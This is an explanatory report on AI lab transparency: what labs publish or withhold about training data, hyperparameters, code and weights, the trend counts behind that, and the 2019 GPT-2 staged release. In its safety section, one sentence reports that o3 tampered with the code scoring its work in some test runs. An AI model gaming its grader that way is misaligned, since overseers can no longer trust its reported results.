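# Will more AI labs withhold their training data, hyperparameters and code?

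## What a lab can publish about a model, and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of existing text. AI labs, the organisations that build these models, include companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. Each lab decides how much to tell outsiders about how it made a model. For much of the 2010s, labs commonly published research papers, often with code, that were detailed enough for other researchers to try to reproduce the work. Many labs now release a model, or sell access to one, but keep much of the method secret. The best-known examples are from OpenAI, which held back the largest version of its model GPT-2 for some months in 2019 and published a report on GPT-4 in 2023 that left out the model's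 size, data and training method.

Whether more labs will withhold their training recipes depends on what counts as the recipe. It has many parts, and labs usually publish some and withhold others.

### How a lab makes a model

Developers start by gathering text from web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, which software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of models from Ai2, describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and a training mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it. A lab can publish the pool, the mix, or just a paragraph about either. The mix matters more to anyone trying to repeat the work, because developers choose its proportions of mathematics, code and ordinary prose, and those choices affect what the model ends up good at.

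Developers clean raw text with programs that remove duplicates, convert PDFs to plain text, discard junk and cut passages that also appear in the tests they plan to use later. These programs are the data-processing code, which a lab can publish or withhold whether or not it publishes the data. An outsider who knows only that a lab "used the web" can't work out which pages were kept.

A lab can also publish the model's architecture, meaning how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. The architecture determines the parameter count, which is the number of adjustable values (weights) in the network.

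Training is then a long series of small corrections to those weights. They start out random. The training code runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ is the full list of weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the direction in which the error on the current batch grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves. (Labs use more elaborate versions of this rule, but the roles are the same.)

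Readers often confuse a model's weights, parameter count and hyperparameters, partly because "parameter" is another word for a weight, while "parameter settings" usually means hyperparameters. Training finds the weights, which are the numbers in $w$. The parameter count is the number of weights. Developers choose the hyperparameters for the run, such as the learning rate $\eta$, the number of examples in a batch and the number of steps. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has published all three for its model DeepSeek-R1. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a learning rate of 0.000003 for the first stage of reinforcement learning and a batch size of 512, made up of 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The model has 671 billion weights, and anyone can download them.

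Disclosure of one of these does not always bring the others along. Someone with the file of weights can count them and see the layers, so a lab that releases weights has in effect released the parameter count and most of the architecture too. But nobody can read the learning rate off the finished weights, or recover the full training data from them. (Strictly speaking the number of layers is itself a hyperparameter. It goes under architecture below, which leaves "hyperparameters" for the settings of the training run.)

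The run also includes the training code and the compute, meaning the hardware, the time and the number of arithmetic operations. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, which they price at $2.75 million. Even detailed compute figures need careful reading. DeepSeek reports a cost of $294,000 for R1, but that covers only the stages that turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1. Training the existing model had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 147,000 for the R1 stages.

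Labs generally train a base model first and then post-train it. A base model continues text and does little else. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it on worked examples and then rewarding it for good answers. Each stage has its own data, hyperparameters and code, so a lab can publish these for one stage and withhold them for another. The lab then either lets people download the weights or keeps them on its own servers and sells API access.

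### Three models, item by item

The table below codes each item for OLMo 3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 as released, described or withheld, based mainly on the developers' reports. The usual labels, "open" and "closed", are too coarse to show how these models differ. "Released" means an outsider can download the item or, if it is a number or a setting, read its value. "Described" means the developer gives specific information but not enough to rebuild the item. "Withheld" means the developer gives only generalities or says nothing. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, but they are a convenient set because outside groups have also coded each of them.

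| Item | OLMo 3 (Ai2) | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model training data | Released | Described: 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books | Withheld, apart from broad categories |
| Post-training data | Released | Described in detail, with a few printed examples | Withheld, apart from broad categories |
| Data-processing code | Released | Withheld | Withheld |
| Architecture | Released | Released | Withheld |
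| Parameter count | Released: 7 and 32 billion | Released: 671 billion | Withheld |
| Hyperparameters | Released, with the training code | Released for post-training | Withheld |
| Training code | Released | Withheld (only code to run the model) | Withheld |
| Compute | Released: chips and days | Released: chips and hours | Withheld |
| Weights | Released | Released | Withheld |

OLMo 3 is about as open as a model gets. Besides the items in the table, Ai2 published training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, an independent assessment of the 32-billion-parameter version, also lists the data, weights and training code as available.

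R1 is an awkward case because DeepSeek describes its post-training data in detail but doesn't let outsiders inspect the full set. Most open-weight models resemble R1 more than they resemble OLMo 3. DeepSeek's description covers 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, and about 800,000 worked examples broken down by subject. The lack of access mattered in early 2025, when media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Outsiders could download the whole model, but they could not check this claim against the training data because the company did not publish it with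 the paper.

In the system card for o3, a report issued alongside the model, OpenAI (2025) says that the training data came from publicly available internet material, partners, and users, human trainers and researchers. That sentence gives no amounts, proportions or specific sources and would fit almost any large commercial model, though one could argue that it counts as "described". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an item-by-item scoring by a research centre at Stanford University, awards no point for it.

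The Stanford scores also give a rough measure of how much the two companies' disclosure differs. On the 34 items about how a developer built its model (including data, labour, compute, code and cost), o3 scores one point, for naming OpenAI's web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. R1 scores 11 in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. OpenAI filled in its own submission, while the Stanford team compiled DeepSeek's (Stanford CRFM, 2025), so the gap probably isn't due to DeepSeek putting more effort into the form. None of the 34 items covers learning rate or batch size, so these scores can't show whether labs are becoming more secretive about hyperparameters.

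Coders also disagree, for reasons that will affect any count. The table above treats R1's compute as a single item and lists it as released. Stanford splits compute into several items. It gives R1 points for hardware and training time but none for the amount of computation, because it requires the number of operations and DeepSeek published chip-hours, from which a reader can only estimate that number. A lab can also disclose more after release, so a coding holds only for the date on which someone made it. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, in a version dated December 2025, lists R1's post-training data as undocumented and reports no peer-reviewed paper. But Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had published a peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September, and the current version of DeepSeek's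 own report has a long section on the data.

Other models fall between these three. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) grades openness on a numerical scale. It gave 89 to the OLMo family and 67 to Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which Nvidia had released with detailed technical reports, tools and large datasets.

### Safety results are a separate matter

None of the rows in the table covers how a model behaves, and OpenAI published a lot about that. The o3 card describes data and training in about three paragraphs, then gives many pages of test results, some of them unflattering. On a set of questions about real people, o3 gave made-up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that o3 tampered with the code that scored its work in 5 of 24 runs of one programming task. In Stanford's scoring, o3 earns points for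 listing the risks OpenAI considered and for publishing tests of them, but none for data size or model size.

So a lab can publish more about safety every year while publishing less about training. An index that adds the two together may stay level even as disclosure about training falls. Incident reports, which are a lab's public accounts of something that went wrong with a model, belong with the safety tests because a lab can also publish more of them while publishing less about training.

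Withholding training data makes the test results a lab does publish less informative. A high score on a capability test means less if the test questions were in the training data, and outsiders can check for that only if they can see the data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that none of the 13 companies they scored adequately disclosed this overlap.

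### Three meanings of "spread"

A prediction that withholding will spread could mean that more labs will withhold (breadth), that labs will withhold more kinds of detail (depth), or that a larger share of models will come from labs that withhold (share). Any one of these could happen without the other two.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, shows how depth can increase without breadth. In 2024 it disclosed the compute used for its flagship model, $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, along with the energy use and carbon emissions. Wan and colleagues report that it disclosed none of the three in 2025. Because AI21 Labs withheld something in both years, this change would not affect a count of labs that withhold anything, but it would add one to a count of labs that withhold compute. Measuring breadth therefore requires specifying which item is counted.

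The share of new models released without their training data can rise even if no lab changes its policy. If five of ten labs withhold their data and each lab releases two models a year, half of the new models come without data. If the five labs that withhold data start releasing six models a year and the others stay at two, the share rises to 30 out of 40, or three quarters. Weighting models by how many people use them could raise or lower that figure.

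New entrants also complicate breadth. A company like DeepSeek, which withholds its training data but releases its weights, adds to the number of labs withholding training data. It doesn't change the number withholding weights, but it lowers the proportion. The plain reading of "will more labs withhold their training data, hyperparameters and code?" is breadth, measured separately for each of the three items. The proportion is usually more informative than the number because the total number of labs keeps growing. Depth and share still matter to anyone who cares what outsiders can learn from the models people use.

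### What a good answer needs

The first step is to count how many labs withhold each item, using the same list of labs and the same rule for each item at different dates. Without this count, it is easy to mistake a few famous cases for a trend.

Counting the labs that withhold information doesn't show why they do. Suppose several labs stopped publishing parameter counts after OpenAI did so with GPT-4. OpenAI's choice may have made theirs more likely, or a common cause, such as sharper competition, may have led them all to stop at about the same time. If labs copy one another, a prominent lab that started publishing again might lead others to do the same, but if a common cause is responsible, one lab's reversal would change little while the pressure lasted. Telling the two explanations apart takes evidence about timing, the reasons labs gave, and labs that chose differently under the same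 pressure.

Incentives also need to be weighed item by item. Fear of a copyright suit gives a company a reason to hide its data, but not its learning rate. A company that fears imitation may well care more about hiding the learning rate.

Finally, the answer should include a forecast that could turn out wrong, such as how many labs on a named list will offer the full training data of their flagship model for download on 31 December 2027. Anyone will be able to check that forecast on that day, whereas "Labs will become more secretive" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

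## Counting how often labs publish data, hyperparameters and code

Most prominent AI models now come without their training data or training code, and withholding code has become much more common since 2020. Most of the evidence comes from two counts. One checks each model on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, and the other scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Neither covers learning rates or batch sizes, so the best available estimate of how often labs publish hyperparameters is a range.

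### Training code, model by model

The longest series of counts comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Epoch chooses by hand because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. The 2026 survey covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without training code and 4 with open-source training code. The other 11 had training code with restrictions on its use, or Epoch listed their status as unknown.

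| Year | Notable models | Without training code | Share | With open-source training code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 22 | 44% |
| 2021 | 78 | 38 | 49% | 34 | 44% |
| 2022 | 91 | 54 | 59% | 31 | 34% |
| 2023 | 119 | 76 | 64% | 30 | 25% |
| 2024 | 98 | 80 | 82% | 12 | 12% |
| 2025 | 95 | 80 | 84% | 4 | 4% |

(The survey's text gives the 2025 figures. The earlier ones come from the labels on its bar chart. They fit the yearly totals, and also the survey's remark that the two groups were about the same size in 2020.)

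The jump from 64% to 82% in 2024 came mostly from a fall in the number of listed models with open-source code, from 30 to 12. The number of models without code rose by only four that year, while the whole list shrank by 21. Labs that used to publish their code may have stopped, or the labs that still publish it may have stopped making models that Epoch considers notable. Yearly totals can't show which happened, and only the first explanation involves a lab changing its mind about publishing code.

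Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and universities working alone made one, after a decade in which industry's share grew steadily. If academics publish code more readily than companies do, which seems likely, part of the rise reflects the change in who builds notable models. The survey doesn't break down code release by type of developer, so I can only guess roughly at the size of this effect.

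Selling access through an API doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API. Even if all 45 came without training code, at least 35 of the other 50 also came without it.

### Thirteen companies and 100 questions

Wan and colleagues, whose index supplied the scores for o3 and R1 above, asked the same questions about a set of companies instead of a list of models. This is closer to measuring breadth, because each company counts once no matter how many models it releases. They looked at the flagship model of each of 13 companies as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote reports on themselves, and the research team wrote the other six with help from an AI agent that searched for relevant documents.

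Two team members then separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could then reply with corrections or new disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it put into the exercise.

The table lists how many of the 13 disclosed each item that bears on the training recipe.

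| Item | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic properties of the model, including its size | 6 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Amount of training data | 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Cost of building the model | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Training data described well enough to rebuild | 1 | IBM |
| Training data open to some outside party | 1 | IBM |
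| Code to train and run the model | 1 | IBM |
| Learning rate and batch size | Not asked | |

Wan and colleagues don't print the total in the first row, but it follows from the other scores they give for the same group of questions. Five of the six companies in that row had released their weights, which reveals the model's size anyway. The sixth, Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, was the only one of the eight companies that kept their flagship's weights private to disclose the model's basic properties. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

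The results are worse for training data. Five questions cover the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, outside access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it. Companies averaged 15% on these questions, and eight scored zero. IBM got all five points, while the other 12 companies averaged about 8%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each got one point, for saying how much data they had used.

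Even IBM's perfect score doesn't show that anyone can download the data. The access question is whether a third party has direct access, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says IBM gives access to "external entities such as auditors". Under the stricter meaning of "released" used earlier, at most one of the 13 companies had released its flagship's training data.

AI21 Labs was open about where its data came from but withheld the data itself. Although it was among the eight companies that scored zero on those five questions, it scored 92% on a separate group of 12 questions about how companies acquire their data, second only to IBM. Its third place overall, with 66 points out of 100, therefore reflects real disclosure about sources, but doesn't mean that outsiders can inspect the data or learn how much there was.

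The sample leans toward big commercial developers. Wan and colleagues deliberately excluded non-profits, so Ai2, whose OLMo models are fully open, could not appear. Some companies they approached declined to take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia's absence matters because it had published large datasets alongside one of its Nemotron models. One in 13 is a fair description of these companies in 2025, but I wouldn't use it as the rate for all AI labs.

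### What is left of the fall from 58 to 40

The index's best-known result is that the average score fell about 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Most of that drop disappears when the comparison is limited to the nine companies that appear in both years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
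| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The five companies that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. So about 11 points of the 17-point drop came from the change in which companies were scored, and about 6 came from lower scores among the companies that stayed.

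Those 6 points aren't a clean measure either, because the questions changed. Only nine of the 100 were unchanged, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, even "text generation", but the 2025 question requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for. A few became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they can earn some points by naming a supplier that holds the information they lack.

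The share of companies that wrote reports on themselves also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the team approached in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. Companies that didn't write one scored about half as high as those that did. One reason is that a company's own report can include unpublished facts that outside researchers couldn't find. Another is that secretive companies may be less willing to write one. Wan and colleagues tried to separate these effects by looking at six questions about things that are public by nature, such as whether the weights are available. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much narrower than the one on the full index, which suggests that the missing reports explain much of the full-index gap.

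Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 when several things changed at once. It faced new questions, it didn't write a report in 2025, and the team scored a different kind of model. Its flagship was the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and Medium 3, whose weights it kept private, in 2025.

The rise from 37 to 58 the year before has a similar problem. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept all 100 questions from the first edition but asked companies for reports instead of searching for public documents. Facts that companies disclosed for the first time during this process added 14.2 points to the average. OpenAI gained one point in total. The team published the reports, so this was still real disclosure, but it makes 2024 an unusually high starting point for measuring a decline. Even that year, scores on the questions about access to training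 data fell from 20% to 7%.

Companies' answers to the same question in different years are better evidence of growing secrecy. Besides dropping the compute, energy and carbon figures mentioned earlier, AI21 Labs gave no corpus size in 2025, after reporting 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta described its training stages and objectives for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, which it released without a technical report.

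One of the listed regressions looks weaker to me. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count that as a partial loss of information. But chip-hours are more useful for estimating the total computation than a number of chips with no training time.

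Each of these examples compares one flagship model with a later one, and Wan and colleagues picked them as examples, so they don't give a rate. IBM also moved in the opposite direction, gaining 12 points on the questions about how it built its model. Still, the examples show that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts they had disclosed a year earlier, which no change in the scoring could cause.

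Compute falls somewhere between the two kinds of evidence, because the questions about it stayed largely the same. Companies scored 17% on compute in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Leaving out the four newcomers raises the 2025 figure only to about 30%. Some of the fall from 2024 is probably because companies disclosed less, though the missing reports would also lower the figure.

### Hyperparameters: a range instead of a count

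Neither project tracks hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, which is a strange omission because they can be expensive to find. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million searching for good hyperparameters. The final pre-training run also cost $2 million.

As a rough estimate from the counts of other items, 7 to 11 of the 13 companies withheld their flagship model's hyperparameters in 2025. Seven companies, Anthropic and the six with no points for model information, didn't say how large their model is, and a lab that withholds that seems very unlikely to publish the learning rate. DeepSeek published its post-training settings for R1, and IBM released code for training its model, which would normally include the settings. It is unclear whether the other four, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Meta and Writer, withheld their hyperparameters.

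The AI Index figure for code works as a rough ceiling in the same way. Complete training code usually comes with its settings, as it does for OLMo 3, but a lab can print its settings in a report and keep the code, as DeepSeek did. Publishing hyperparameters should therefore be more common than publishing code. If so, the share of notable models without hyperparameters in 2025 was below 84%, perhaps well below it. (Code without the settings would break this argument, so a proper count would have to open the files.)

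There is less evidence about the flagship models of late 2026, but it points toward secrecy. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web summary of the AI Index chapter, says that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for some of their most resource-intensive systems. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, went through a timeline of leading models in December 2026 and found no training-compute figures from the developers. Almost all of the models from the past year lacked even an outside estimate, and such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30.

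None of this directly shows whether labs publish their learning rates. A company that withholds its model's size, data and compute is unlikely to publish its learning rate, but open-weight developers might or might not, so they are the ones worth counting. A useful count would fix a list of ten labs in advance, take each lab's flagship model on a set date, and record parameter count, number of training tokens, learning rate and batch size in separate columns. It would also need to separate pre-training from post-training, because otherwise R1's published settings would count as a full disclosure of how DeepSeek trained the model.

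### Open weights and open data

The figures so far combine models that people can download with models that they can't. Labs that release a model's weights often withhold the rest. In Stanford's 2025 index, five of the 13 companies released their flagship model's weights, but only IBM among them also released the code for training it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half of the index.

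*The State of Open Source AI* (August 2026), a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked 16 notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. None came with the "data recipe" that the definition asks for. Yet the report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code together. Either that model was not among the 16 or it fell short of the standard Mozilla applied. So fully open models exist, but a list of the best-known releases can easily include none of them.

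Downloads have shifted in the same direction. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, a total of 2,875 models with about half of all downloads on the site. Trained annotators recorded what each developer had disclosed. Models whose developers disclosed available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

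That is the largest study of the question and the fall is large, but a change in what people download could produce much of it, even if no lab changed its policy on data. Before late 2022, the popular models were mostly small programs for classifying text and images or measuring how similar they are, with an average of 217 million parameters. Image and text generators then replaced them as the most popular models. Many downloads are now also of models repackaged by someone other than their developer, for example by compressing them to run on a laptop. One group that does this, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

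Longpre and colleagues measured share weighted by use, which is a poor guide to how widespread disclosure is among labs. Their measure of share is also incomplete, because models available only through an API don't appear on Hugging Face. Including those models would almost certainly lower the 2025 figure.

### Denominators and partial credit

The percentages depend on which models are counted. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for about 42 of the 95 notable models in 2025, so their release schedules can move the AI Index percentages. Epoch also keeps adding models from past years to the list, and Stanford HAI's two versions of the same chapter give different counts for 2025. The full report lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China, while the web summary lists 59 and 35. Anyone comparing this year's percentage with last year's should take both from the same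 edition.

The results also depend on which of a company's models are counted. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, graded 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU AI Act. The average was 64.1% of the available points, compared with Stanford's 40, partly because the two assessed different models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models scored 31 out of 42 and made *MÖVE*'s top ten. Stanford assessed o3, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and gave it one point out of 34 for disclosing how it was built. Both results can be right, because a company can document a model it gives away while saying almost nothing about one it sells.

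The questions also explain some of the gap. *MÖVE* awards up to two points for each answer, so a partial answer could earn credit. That is reasonable for comparing documentation, but it would distort a count of withholding, because nearly every lab says something about its data. Under a lenient rule, OpenAI's sentence about public, partner and user data for o3 would earn a point, and a count made that way would find that hardly any lab withholds training data.

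A strict yes-or-no rule has the opposite weakness: it can miss a gradual loss of detail. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. The second answer is vaguer, but AI21's score for the question stayed the same.

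## Testing whether GPT-2 set a precedent, 2019 to 2022

The yearly counts of training code begin in 2020, the year after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model, so they can't show whether that decision made other labs more secretive. The evidence has to come from what individual labs held back after February 2019 and their reasons for doing so.

OpenAI's decision counts as a precedent if other labs acted later, cited it, withheld the same items and had no separate reason to withhold them. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company that sells access to its model has a reason to keep the weights private regardless of what OpenAI did. A lab that followed OpenAI's example despite thinking it was wrong about the danger would be much better evidence of a precedent.

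Other labs may have withheld their work for the same reasons OpenAI did, rather than because GPT-2 set a precedent. By 2019 several labs were close to building models that could write convincing articles, and misinformation on Facebook had become a political issue in the United States. Either could have made labs more cautious. Citations of OpenAI help to separate the two explanations but can't settle the question, because a lab can cite OpenAI to make a commercial decision look responsible, or follow OpenAI without admitting it.

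### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It announced the model in February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*, and released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. Its list of withheld items did not include hyperparameters.

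OpenAI wanted other labs to take notice. In the post, it called the decision an experiment and said it hoped the decision would serve as a case study for the field. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It quotes a senior OpenAI employee who described the decision as partly symbolic. The employee worried that if labs didn't start changing their publication habits while the stakes were low, they wouldn't be ready to change them five years later.

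OpenAI developed the plan as it went along. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the name "staged release" for publishing larger and larger versions over time and watching for misuse in between.

| Date (2019) | Largest version released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Technical paper, code for generating text |
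| May | 355 million | Samples of the models' output, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A report on the process, a draft agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the release process, gave two main reasons for completing it. OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse, and it thought motivated people could now rebuild the model even if the company withheld it. The senior employee also admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models already in circulation had contributed to the decision.

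The November 2019 release, usually called the full release, was complete only for the weights, which OpenAI had delayed by nine months. It included the largest model and code but not the 8 million pages of training text, most of which OpenAI was still withholding.

### The labs that followed

In August 2019 OpenAI named two groups that had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". One was Hugging Face, then a company building a chatbot. The other was a team from Ai2 and the University of Washington that had built Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news articles. Shevlane found several more developers that withheld something.

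| Developer and model | What it held back | Did it point to OpenAI's example? | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, its own GPT-2-style model | Larger model | Yes, in public | Expected OpenAI to release soon anyway |
| AI21 Labs, HAIM | Larger model | Yes, in public | None given |
| Ai2 and University of Washington, Grover | Largest text generator, until September 2019 | Indirectly, in an interview | Objections from other researchers |
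| Nvidia, Megatron | Weights | Only by an OpenAI employee's account | Little to gain from giving weights away |
| Microsoft, Turing-NLG | Weights | Only by an OpenAI employee's account | Unknown |
| Google, a 2.6-billion-weight chatbot | Weights | No | Worries about the chatbot's safety and bias |

AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a lab following a precedent. It released only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator, HAIM, to match what OpenAI and the Grover team had made public. Although it said that people were exaggerating the danger of fake news and that it doubted whether suppressing the technology was feasible, it held back the larger model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. It said that it was following their lead "for now".

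Hugging Face comes close to having followed a precedent. It announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2. The company deferred to OpenAI, but more out of professional courtesy than because of any new rule about dangerous models.

Grover is a weaker example than OpenAI's description suggests. Its developers initially withheld the largest generator from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email. They published their training code, which OpenAI had not done, and released the largest model two months before OpenAI released its own. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was keeping such models from researchers, who needed them to develop defences. Zellers held the model back at first because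 releasing it straight away might "rub people the wrong way". So OpenAI's decision, or the debate around it, did create social pressure against releasing models, at least for a few months.

The evidence about the larger companies is weaker. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity, and that Microsoft withheld Turing-NLG because of concerns about machine-written text. An OpenAI employee would have had reason to see OpenAI's influence in these decisions, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built the Google, Microsoft and Facebook models. Nvidia's decision also made commercial sense, because the company sells the chips that developers use to train models. Publishing the training code for Megatron encouraged people to buy those chips, while publishing finished weights would have done less for sales.

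All six developers held back weights. Grover's team and Nvidia published their training code, and there is no record that any of the six withheld its data because OpenAI had. As far as the evidence shows, the only practice that spread from GPT-2 in 2019 was delaying the release of a large model's weights.

Companies found it easier than universities did to withhold risky work, which Shevlane attributes to how they operate. Large industrial labs review papers before publication and can block them, and they employ lawyers, policy staff and press officers who worry about risky releases. A university department has little power to stop a student from posting a model. One major machine-learning conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, so some were bound not to follow a precedent that depended on everyone's cooperation.

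### The labs that didn't

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling trained their own 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and put it online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. The students adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its hyperparameters, so Grover's developers, whom OpenAI counted as following its example, had supplied much of what the students needed to get around OpenAI's delay.

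They also rebuilt the dataset. OpenAI had said it collected pages linked from popular Reddit posts, but had given few details of how it cleaned them. The students gathered pages the same way, chose their own filters and published the result as OpenWebTextCorpus. According to Shevlane, they had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access to it. Here OpenAI's withholding led directly to the release of a comparable model and dataset.

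In September, Salesforce openly released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, after consulting the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and research groups. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* argues that researchers need access to such tools to guard against their misuse. Salesforce had clearly considered the debate about GPT-2, since it reviewed the risks and defended its decision, but it reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI about releasing the weights.

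The biggest counterexample is T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, which Google published with its dataset and code in October 2019, before OpenAI had finished its staged release of GPT-2. T5 was more than seven times the size of the model that OpenAI was still holding back. Google may have considered T5 less risky because it had designed the model for tasks such as translation and summarising, and not mainly for writing long passages. Three months later, Google withheld the much smaller chatbot listed in the table. Google could have reached both decisions by judging each model separately, but not by following a general rule learned from GPT-2.

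Google also worked against the precedent, though less visibly. Its cloud-computing team gave free computing time to several groups building GPT-2-like models. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that the projects were good marketing for Google's own chips, which were then the easiest way to train such models. The cloud team asked the students to release their model quietly.

### How researchers reacted

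Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision, and their objections help explain why it didn't become a rule. Some thought GPT-2 was too small an advance to deserve special treatment. One joked on Twitter that the model must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 points. Others took the warning as a boast, since a lab that calls its model uniquely dangerous is also claiming to have built something new. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some people saw the decision as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt.

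A more practical complaint was about access. OpenAI let some journalists try GPT-2 before most scientists could, and by August it had given the larger versions to only four partner research groups. Researchers who regarded the model's risks as a scientific question could not study them. Shevlane, who is otherwise sympathetic to staged release, thinks this weakened the scheme because some of the people OpenAI shut out later built their own versions.

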